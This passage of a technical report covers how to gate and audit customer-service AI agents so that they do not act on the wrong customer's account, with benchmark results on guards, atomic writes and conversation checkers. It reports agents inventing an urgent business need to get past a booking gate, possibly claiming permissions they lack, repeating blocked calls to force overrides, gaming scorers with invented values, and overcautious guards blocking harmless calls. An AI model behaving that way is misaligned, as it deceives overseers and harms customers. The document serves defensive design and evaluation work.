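A shop can't use the most effective notice as it stands, because "This order belongs to C2" would reveal to C1 who placed the order. The notice about a failed precondition achieved most of the reduction, though. The shop's gate could return a message that the order is not on the verified customer's account and that the agent should ask the customer to check the number. It should return the same message when the order does not exist, so that a thief can't find out which order numbers are real by trying them.

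An explanation can also show the agent how to get past the gate. In the travel tasks, a booking tool rejected business class with a message that an urgent business need was required. Anand and colleagues found that unguarded agents often then made one up. Likewise, if the shop's gate returns a message that C1 needs C2's permission, an agent may falsely report that C1 has it. This is another reason to take permissions only from the company's records.

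A worse problem is that advice on the next permitted call could get a mismatched refund accepted. When an agent books too early, MENTOR's advice is to check the distance first, and it includes the exact call to make. Similar advice for refund(O9) would be to look up C2. If the agent has already opened O9 and then C2's profile, it may have C2's email address. It could pass this address to the lookup tool itself, and the some-owner rule would then accept the refund. The one-customer rule prevents this. The gate should also require lookup details to come from the customer's messages, and it should advise the agent to ask the customer a question rather than make a tool call.

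Agents still need some advice, because they may get stuck if they can't find a permitted step. In one of Anand and colleagues' airline tests, the language-model guard DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches. It kept requiring a confirmation that the manual did not require for them. In the business-class tests, the rule-based guard AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and 5 of the runs ended without any flight.

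### Why the gate should not swap the order

Suppose the gate changes the proposed refund from O9 to O7, which C1 owns. C1 may have mistyped the number of a third order, O8, or may have meant O9, which a partner placed. In either case, C1 gets a refund for goods that C1 wanted to keep. The monitor can't detect this mistake, because the new call satisfies every ownership rule.

LeanGuard can also search for a corrected call. It tries up to 32 candidate edits and returns one only with a proof that the policy allows it. The developer has to define which edits preserve the user's intent. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on 252 refused calls with faulty arguments. It found a permitted edit for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds.

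Most of these corrections were obvious. In 64 cases, the agent had tried to send a refund to the wrong place, and the search chose the order's original payment method, a destination the policy names explicitly. Another 18 corrections replaced a travel certificate with a card as payment for a flight change. None of the 252 calls failed an ownership rule, so the experiment does not test the swap from O9 to O7.

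The policy specifies who may get a refund on an order, but not which order C1 has in mind, so no developer could define an intent-preserving edit for that case in advance. Proving that the shop may refund O7 does not help, because nobody has asked for that refund.

The search also ran after the conversations had ended, so the agents never saw its suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is consistent with the corrections being good, but agents that find the right call may simply be doing better overall.

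A safer response is for the agent to show C1 their own orders and ask which one they mean. C1 then has to confirm the new call. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact action, arguments and record, so a "yes" to a refund on O9 would not authorise one on O7.

### Why a repeated call must stay blocked

AgentLTL checks tool calls against temporal rules that contain variables. To check a rule that starts with "for every x", it collects the values of x that have appeared in the trace, substitutes each one into the rule and checks each resulting rule separately. If the trace contains customers C1 and C2, a rule about every customer becomes one rule about C1 and another about C2.

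A "for every x" rule is automatically true if no value of x has appeared. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem with a rule that every name or file in an answer must appear in an earlier tool result. An agent that refused to answer passed because its answer contained nothing to check. In AgentLTL, the every-owner rule could therefore pass automatically even when an order has a recorded owner. If the agent never opened order O9, the trace may not contain its owner, so the gate has to look up the owner itself.

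Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings on seven models. In the baseline, the agent runs freely and the system scores the trace afterwards. Block-and-warn refuses a bad call and warns the agent, but if the agent's next call is identical, the system treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. Soft-block has no override, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model had 360 runs in each setting, and its score is the weighted share of rules it followed.

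| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the score of five models, and soft-block gave the lowest score for three. The test tools only did arithmetic, so a wrong call harmed nobody and letting the agent continue usually helped. Elkoussy and Perez report that agents rarely repeated a blocked call.

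For an identity rule, the override defeats the purpose of the gate. The agent proposes refund(O9), gets a warning and proposes it again, and C1 receives C2's money. Repeating the call provides no new evidence that C1 may act on O9. The agent may have repeated it only because it didn't understand the warning or because the customer insisted. Sankar and colleagues observed repeats after bare refusals, which suggests that this would happen fairly often with small models.

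The gate should therefore return the same decision until the evidence changes, for example because the company's records now show that C2 has authorised C1. To limit how long the customer can argue, it can transfer them to an employee after perhaps three refused orders in one conversation, whether they are the same order or different ones. This limit also catches someone who is trying order numbers at random.

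### Taking the account out of the model's hands

A developer can also design the tools so that the agent can't name the wrong account. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for voice agents that answer a utility company's billing line. The caller gives an account number, a full name and either the last four digits of a card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. If the details match, the server records the account. Later tools act on that account and don't accept an account identifier from the model.

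No account tool works until verification succeeds, and verification locks after three failed attempts. The agent can transfer the caller to a person at any time. After a failed attempt, the verification tool reports how many attempts remain but not which detail was wrong.

The shop could build its address tool this way. After verified(C1), a call to change "the customer's address" can only change C1's. The entity-bound rule then holds automatically, even if C1 pastes in C2's identifier or a tool result contains a malicious instruction to use it.

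Meyer and colleagues tested 14 voice systems on 100 tasks, three times each. In 99.0% of the calls they graded, the agent neither used an account tool nor disclosed anything before verification. That figure includes calls in which the agent never verified anybody and so had no access. Agents made the required account changes in only 54.8% of calls. Locking the tools to one account protects other customers, but it does not ensure that the agent makes the right changes to that account.

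The check also doesn't help if the lookup chose the wrong person. The benchmark's verification tool accepts similar-sounding names to allow for speech recognition errors, and 1,027 of the 4,200 calls passed verification only because of this. The caller still had to give an account number and another detail, which limits the risk. A tool that matched on the name alone could lock the whole conversation to a stranger's account.

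This design is enough when each customer has one account and every tool acts on the account as a whole. In other cases, the shop still needs a check on each call:

- **The tool takes a record identifier.** The shop's return tool needs an order number because C1 may have several orders. The agent can still supply O9, so the server has to compare its owner with the verified customer.
- **The customer has several accounts.** If C1 has a personal account and a business account, someone has to choose between them. The tool can offer a list from the server and reject any account that the verification does not cover.
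- **The customer represents somebody else.** The session needs separate fields for the person verified and the account they are acting on. Each write needs a check that the permission is still valid.
- **The agent can run the lookup again.** If a new lookup replaces the account in the session, an agent that has C2's details can switch to C2. The one-customer rule prevents this.

Some conversations also have more than one participant. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which each user has a secret key for signing messages. Software outside the model treats the sender of the latest valid message as the active user, and every tool call must include that message's identifier. If C3 sends a message after C1 in the same chat, the agent switches to C3's rights. A shop's customers are unlikely to have signing keys, but a login can identify the sender instead if the server attaches it to each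 message.

### When information is missing

If the ownership query fails, the gate should refuse the write, just as it would for an order with no owner. LeanGuard distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and it allows a call only if every relevant part of the check ran without an error.

The distinction between "false" and an error matters most when a rule contains "not". Suppose the rule for authorised representatives includes the condition "not revoked", and the query for revocations times out. If the gate records the result as "false", then "not revoked" becomes true and the refund goes through. If it records an error, it blocks the refund.

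MENTOR leaves more of this to the rule writer. A missing field becomes an empty value, so a rule that depends on an earlier lookup must explicitly require that the lookup took place. Otherwise, two empty values could match in an ownership check, just as two identical error texts could.

Refusing by default also blocks legitimate calls. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because of a technical fault in how it handled prices rather than a violation. In a separate test on medical tasks, it blocked the registration of new patients, so most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. In a shop, a faulty rule on the lookup tools would do similar damage, because every later step depends on them. Developers should count refusals caused by errors separately from real violations and send an alert when those errors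 rise.

### Between the check and the write

A gate can approve a call based on facts that change before the call runs. C2 might revoke C1's permission a moment after the check, or the shop might move O7 to another account.

Zheng and colleagues measured this problem in a PostgreSQL database. One version of their software read the record, checked the conditions and then wrote the change as a separate step. When they forced another process to act between the check and the write, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When they put the conditions inside the write, no write was unsafe under the conditions they declared.

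For the shop, such a write could look like this:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'return requested'
WHERE id = 'O7' AND owner = 'C1'
```

The database checks the owner and changes the order in one step. If C1 no longer owns O7, the database changes nothing and the tool reports a refusal. The value C1 must come from the session, not the model. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in a guard that compared the record's version number with the one the agent expected. When the model supplied the expected number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the model sometimes gave a wrong number that matched the changed record. There were no unsafe writes when the software supplied the number it had recorded.

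Comparing versions also blocks safe calls after harmless changes. If a warehouse employee adds a note to O7, the version changes even though the owner stays the same. In the tests, the version check blocked 80% of the calls that were still safe, while checking the actual conditions blocked none of them.

The single-step write protects only facts in the row it changes, and joint owners and representatives are usually recorded in separate tables. Zheng and colleagues tested a deletion that was safe only if no other table referred to the item. Even when the same statement checked the second table, the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials where another process was adding a reference at the same time. The deletion worked once both processes had to lock the same row first. The shop can do this by making the refund and any change to C2's permissions lock C2's customer row before they start.

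The forced timing exaggerates the everyday risk. When changes arrived at random moments, a separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. In a chat, the gap between the check and the write is longer if the gate checks ownership early and the agent then waits for the customer's "yes", so the gate should check again immediately before the write.

A refund also depends on a payment company's systems, which are outside the shop's database. If the connection drops, the shop may not know whether the refund went through. LeanGuard records a reservation before it runs a tool, so a one-time action becomes unavailable immediately. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and does not retry automatically. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate that likewise uses up the customer's approval before the tool runs. These reservations prevent a second refund on O7, but they don't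 recheck who owns O7.

### How long the check takes

| Measurement | Time |
|---|---|
| Conditions inside the write, in Zheng and colleagues' database | 0.19 ms |
| Full database transaction with the strictest isolation | 0.68 ms |
| LeanGuard's search for a corrected call | 2 ms |

These are median times. Sankar and colleagues don't report how long LeanGuard takes to allow or refuse a call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which describes a commercial product, reports about 2.6 microseconds for an authorisation check in a test setup and about 190 milliseconds when a second language model inspects the request. Those are the vendor's own figures, but the gap is so large that the authorisation check is probably still much faster.

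Anand and colleagues timed whole tool calls, including the time the model took to write them. On the retail tasks, Gemma 4 took 0.75 seconds per call without a guard, 0.92 with MENTOR's text advice and 2.75 with DynaGuard. The slowest part of checking the shop's identity rule is likely to be looking up the order's owner, which a database can usually do in milliseconds. A customer waiting for the model's next message would not notice the delay.

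## Scoring recorded conversations for verification coverage

A gate checks one call at a time. To find out how often an agent changes the wrong customer's records, a team also has to score finished conversations, from a benchmark or its own logs, using a program called a checker. For the identity duty, the checker has to determine whether a verification happened and which customers and records it entitles the agent to act on (its verification coverage). A lookup of C1 covers C1's profile and order O7, but not C2's order O9. Some published checkers test only whether a verification happened, and others don't test even that.

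### Three designs on four traces

A final-state checker, such as τ-bench's, compares the final database with the expected one. An order checker applies the order-only rule. A coverage checker keeps a set of verified customers and consults it at every read and write:

```
covered = empty set
for each event, in order:
    if it is verified(c):
        add c to covered
    if it is read(r) or write(r):
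        owners = the owners of r at that moment
        if no owner is in covered:
            report the event, r and owners
```

The reads that the agent needs for verification stay exempt, as in the rules above.

The table shows the verdicts of all three designs on four short traces. The customer is C1 in the first three traces and C2 in the fourth. The expected database contains a refund on O7 for the first two, no refund for the third, and a refund on O9 for the fourth. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

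| Trace | Final state | Order of calls | Coverage set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: verified(C1), refund(O7) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| No verification: refund(O7) | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
| Wrong customer: verified(C1), refund(O9) | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| Too late: refund(O9), verified(C2) | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |

The final-state checker misses the second and fourth traces because the right order got its refund in the end. The order checker catches those two but misses the third. It would also accept the fourth trace if the conversation had started with verified(C1).

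The coverage checker gets all four right, and the designs also differ on reads. In the trace verified(C1), read(O9), the agent opens another customer's order but changes nothing, so the final database is as expected. The order checker also accepts the read, and only the coverage checker reports it.

The set can also hold narrower permissions. If the customer has authenticated only for order O7, the checker adds O7 to the set instead of C1, and then looks in the set for the record itself as well as its owners. The checker empties the set when the caller changes. To enforce the one-customer rule, it reports any lookup that would add a second customer.

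### What a verification log adds

A benchmark can make verification visible in the final database by having the agent record it there. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) does this in 97 customer service tasks at a fictional bank, where the score depends on the final database. The agent must check that the customer correctly gives two of four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. It then calls `log_verification` with the customer's name, identifier and other details, which adds an entry to the bank's verification records.

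With this log, a final-state checker rejects the second trace in the table because the entry for C1 is missing. If the agent logs C2 and then changes C1's account, the checker detects that too, since the log differs from the expected one. It never compares the log with the account's owner, because the expected answer for the task already includes the right customer. A bank scoring its live conversations would have no expected answer, so it would have to compare the log with the account's owner itself.

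The late verification can still pass, because the final database contains the same refund and log entry in either order. A checker could catch it only by comparing when the two entries were made. The log also doesn't show whether the agent verified the customer, since an agent that logs C2 without asking any questions leaves the same entry as one that checked two details. Agent-C's record of customer approvals has the same weakness.

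### A checker that accepted a date of birth

In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a checker from the task description and the starting database, before seeing any conversation to judge. One case uses a task from the τ-Knowledge bank in which a customer, Yuki Nakamura, asks whether her spending earns her a rebate on a card's annual fee. By the end of the conversation, the database should contain her application for another card.

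The researchers deleted two messages from a copy of a successful run: the call that logs the verification and that call's result. They gave the original run, the edited copy and an empty run to two generated checkers. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, wrote one checker, and Veritas, which is OpenCode with extra instructions and a library of rules, wrote the other.

| Run | Benchmark's own checker | OpenCode's checker | Veritas's checker |
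|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Without the log entry | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| Empty | rejects | rejects | rejects |

OpenCode's checker accepts either of two kinds of evidence. In simplified form, its test is:

```
verified = the log has a new entry for this customer
           OR (the customer's messages contain any of
                 "05/12/1991", "3421", "97205", ...
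               AND the agent's messages contain any of
                 "date of birth", "verify", "identity", ...)
```

The second half is very easy to satisfy. One matching detail is enough, although the bank requires two. The word "verify" can come from any message, so a customer who mentions a zip code and an agent who offers to verify a transaction would together count as an identity check. The test also doesn't check message order, so messages sent after the write can count.

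In OpenCode's favor, the customer in the edited run gave her date of birth and address when the agent asked. The agent may have checked her identity properly and only failed to log the check. But her messages show only what she typed, and a checker still has to compare that with the bank's records. Veritas avoids this problem with an instruction to go by the database whenever it can show whether the agent met a requirement.

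That instruction works less well when the agent writes the database entry itself. A stricter checker for this bank would require the log entry and also confirm that two details in the customer's earlier messages match the record of the customer named in the entry. This would catch an agent that logs a verification it never carried out.

A single case can't show how often generated checkers make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues measured how well checkers agreed with the benchmark's own verdicts over 58 airline and banking tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Veritas scored 0.79 and OpenCode 0.56. Scores for other configurations varied by up to 0.08 between repeated runs, so the gap is probably real. However, the researchers had constructed or edited most of the agent runs that the checkers judged.

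### Replaying the state at each call

A checker that reads events in order must identify who owned each record when the agent acted. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) describe Fiducia-bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out a bank's checks on new customers. Its checker starts with a fresh copy of the records, repeats the agent's calls one by one, and applies each rule to the records as they were at that moment. If O9's owner changed during a conversation, a coverage checker built this way would use the right owner for each call.

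Replay works only if the tools give the same results every time. A shop can't rerun last month's refunds against its live systems, so it needs a saved copy of the records or the dated ownership table described earlier.

Fiducia-bench's environment also keeps the audit log. For every call, it records the tool, the arguments, a short fingerprint of the result and the component that made the call. Unlike in the τ-Knowledge bank, the agent cannot add an entry for a check it never ran.

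The benchmark has ten rules, built from four templates. One template, `require_before`, requires a particular call to come before another. Li and Wang do not state whether it also compares the customers in the two calls, so a `require_before` rule may check only the order of the calls. The log includes the calls' arguments, so the comparison would be possible.

Most of their tasks would hardly reveal the difference, since each case file belongs to one customer. It could show up in one scenario, where a company applies for an account and the agent has to find out that somebody else ultimately owns the company, screen that person and escalate the case. If the agent screened only the company, a rule that accepts any earlier screening would still be satisfied.

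### Why the arguments matter

A checker can have a complete record of every call and still fail to check the part that identifies the customer. Anand and colleagues found a related fault in SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow written business procedures. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as whether a patient's insurance is valid, then passes the results to the `registerPatient` tool.

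SOP-Bench's version of the registration tool ignores its arguments and returns the stored correct answer for the patient. The scorer reads only the tools' outputs, so an agent can ignore every lookup, register the patient with invented values and still get full marks. Of the runs SOP-Bench counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that did not match the lookups.

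These figures don't measure wrong-account writes, because the mismatched values were statuses, not identities. But the same scorer would miss wrong-account writes too. If a refund tool returned "return requested" for every order, a checker that reads only outputs couldn't distinguish refund(O7) from refund(O9).

MENTOR keeps a separate history for each entity, which holds what a coverage checker needs. A rule can check whether the entity has an earlier event of a given kind, count such events, or retrieve a value from the latest one. Before comparing identifiers, MENTOR converts them to text, trims spaces at either end and ignores capitalization, so " c1" and "C1" match.

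*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, used by EVA-Bench, a benchmark for voice agents. EVA-Bench compares a hash of the final database (a short code computed from its contents) with the expected one. It checks the order of authentication through a separate session field that the hash leaves out. Such a field can record who passed authentication and when, without changing the expected database. To confirm that each write acted on the verified customer, the checker also has to compare the customer in that field with the owner of the record.

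### Asking a language model to judge the procedure

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final database state by breaking the rules. Cao and colleagues tested three 2025 models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge the conversations, giving it the policy, the task's expected outcome and the full transcript.

The judge gives each conversation six marks of 0 or 1, for whether the agent followed the policy in its actions, stated the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. The researchers multiply these marks by the benchmark's own 0 or 1 for success, so a single violation makes the final score 0.

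| Model | Retail successes | Retail, no violation | Airline successes | Airline, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the tasks. Much of this came from agents misstating the rules or inventing details such as prices, so the figures are a poor measure of identity verification.

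A separate measure, identity accuracy, does bind to the customer by checking whether the accounts the agent refers to match the authenticated session. Cao and colleagues left it out of the multiplication because every model scored 1.00, so the omission changed no result in their study. A team that reuses the method should put it back. Otherwise, a write to the wrong account cancels the success only if the judge marks it as a policy breach.

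The perfect score is weak evidence that agents never act on the wrong account, since τ-bench gives them few chances to do so. Cao and colleagues also checked the judge by reading violations it had reported. They confirmed about 94% of the 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks, so false alarms were rare, but this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

In other benchmarks, the judge answers narrower questions. Meyer and colleagues write one to three pass-or-fail statements for each of 100 phone calls to a bank's card service. The judge reads a single record containing the conversation, the tool calls with their arguments, and the database rows the calls returned. A statement can therefore require that no card is changed before the caller passes verification, or that what the agent says matches the database.

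*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) takes a similar approach to attacks on the τ-Knowledge bank. In ten of its tasks, the request passes every control except one. In one of these, the account that would receive a transfer belongs to a different owner. These tasks are a good test because the failed control is the agent's only reason to refuse. Across all 107 attacks, each run once per agent, four agents behaved safely in 49% to 65% of cases.

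Judges are useful for assessing what the agent tells the customer. In both banks, the agent has to open a customer's record to check the answers, but it must not reveal anything from the record until the answers match. A coverage set can't detect whether the agent reveals something too early, because the record legitimately appears in the trace.

Checking each call by looking up its customer in the set of verified customers takes less computation than using a model as a judge, and it always gives the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, by having it score identical input twice. Its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, even with its randomness setting at zero.

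### The identity-swap test

A short test shows whether any of these checkers binds verification to a customer. Take a trace that the checker accepts, change only the verified customer, and require the verdict to flip:

```
verified(C1), refund(O7)    must pass
verified(C2), refund(O7)    must fail
```

An order checker accepts both. A final-state checker without a verification log does too, because the database is the same either way.

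The tester changes the customer identifier in the lookup's result in a recorded trace. If the verdict stays the same, the extractor may be reading the customer from the call's arguments or from the dialogue. If the checker replays calls, it will regenerate the old result, so the tester has to change the email address in the call instead. If the environment keeps a verification log, the tester has to change the log entry as well.

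C2 must be a real customer with no rights over O7. A made-up identifier could fail simply because no such customer exists, which would make the test seem to work. A joint owner or an authorised representative should pass. The tester should also check that the reported reason names O7 and its owner.

Zhang and colleagues audited benchmark checkers and found that they missed some edits of this size. They took the reference solution for each of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and made near-misses by removing a step or slightly changing one argument. The official checker caught every near-miss on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one near-miss and caught 53% of them on average. In the remaining 24, the correct outcome changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison.

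The audit also covered Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. One of its checkers compares five totals but doesn't verify which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Testing the checker with swapped customer identities would have exposed this flaw.

Zhang and colleagues also test their test suite by deleting one check from the checker and requiring at least one trace to reveal the deletion. For a coverage checker, the developer would remove the comparison with the record's owner and rerun the suite. If every trace still gets the right verdict, the suite contains no working identity swap.

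The swap can't expose the same-name collision because it depends on the lookup having returned the right person. The released τ-bench tasks don't contain that collision either.

### Lawful variations that must still pass

A checker that rejects everything would pass the identity-swap test's second line. The suite therefore needs changes that keep the conversation lawful:

| Variation on a correct trace | Likely fault if the checker rejects it |
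|---|---|
| The agent finds C1 by name and zip code instead of email | it recognises only one lookup tool |
| The agent looks up C1 twice | it treats the repeat as a second customer |
| The agent opens C1's profile before the refund | it demands one exact sequence of calls |
| The agent verifies C3 and refunds O5, which C1 and C3 own | it requires every owner |
| C1 also asks for and gets a refund on O8 | it allows only the changes the task's author foresaw |

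The last fault occurred in an airline task that Cao and colleagues examined. A customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking instead, which she accepted. The conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking, so the database stayed unchanged and GPT-5 got full marks. It would have scored zero if it had made the booking, even though the policy allowed it.

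Zhang and colleagues found no τ²-bench task whose checker rejected a lawful variation, but their variations, such as an extra read-only call, were too mild to uncover this fault. Generated checkers mostly err by being too strict. On a set of command-line tasks, the checkers Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. A team that has a model write its identity checker should therefore expect false alarms and include plenty of lawful traces.

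### Counting violations

Once the checker works, the team has to choose what to count. Suppose it scores 100 conversations in which the agent made 200 successful writes to the records of 80 different customers. Three conversations contain wrong-account writes:

| Conversation | Verified | Wrong-account writes |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | C1 | five, all to C2's orders |
| K2 | C3 | one to C2's order, one to C4's |
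| K3 | C5 | one to C2's profile |

This gives three rates:

- **Per write:** 8 of 200, or 4%.
- **Per conversation:** 3 of 100, or 3%.
- **Per customer:** 2 of 80, or 2.5%, because only C2 and C4 were affected.

The rate per conversation is the best general measure of how often the agent goes wrong. One conversation with many wrong writes can sharply raise the rate per write. If the agent had stopped after the first wrong write in K1, there would be 4 violations among 196 writes, or about 2%, although the same three conversations would still have gone wrong. The company can use the count per customer to see how many people it has to contact. C2 was affected in three separate conversations, which might mean that someone is targeting C2's account.

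For consistency, a call that changes three orders counts as three writes. A call that a gate refused or that returned an error counts as an attempt, in a separate column. Wrong reads also get their own column, since they leak data but move no money. The team should publish the raw counts too, because an agent that becomes more cautious makes fewer writes, so its violations per write can rise even as its total violations fall.

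The rates also depend on how often the agent had a chance to fail. Suppose another customer's order number came up in only 12 of the 100 conversations, including all three bad ones. The agent failed in 3 of those 12, or 25%, which is a better guide to what a thief could achieve than the overall 3%.

Even if 100 recorded conversations contain no wrong-account writes, the agent could still be making them in nearly 3% of conversations. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent conversations is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team should base this calculation on the number of conversations rather than the number of writes, since writes in the same conversation tend to go wrong together.

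False alarms matter more as violations become rarer. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations contain a wrong-account write. The checker finds all 50, but its benign firing rate is 2%, meaning that it also reports a violation in 2% of the harmless conversations. That adds 199 false alarms, so about four out of five reports are wrong. Before the team publishes a violation rate, it should have people read a sample of the reports and a sample of the conversations that passed.

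When several agents share the work, the log should show which one verified the customer and which one made the write. Li and Wang split one agent into a coordinator and helpers that exchange written summaries. When a fact had to pass through two summaries, Qwen2.5-32B found the deciding fact 26 times but failed to pass it on in 22 of them. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini failed once in 18. The component that then broke the rule had never received the fact, so a company that counted violations only by the agent that issued the refund could fix the wrong agent.
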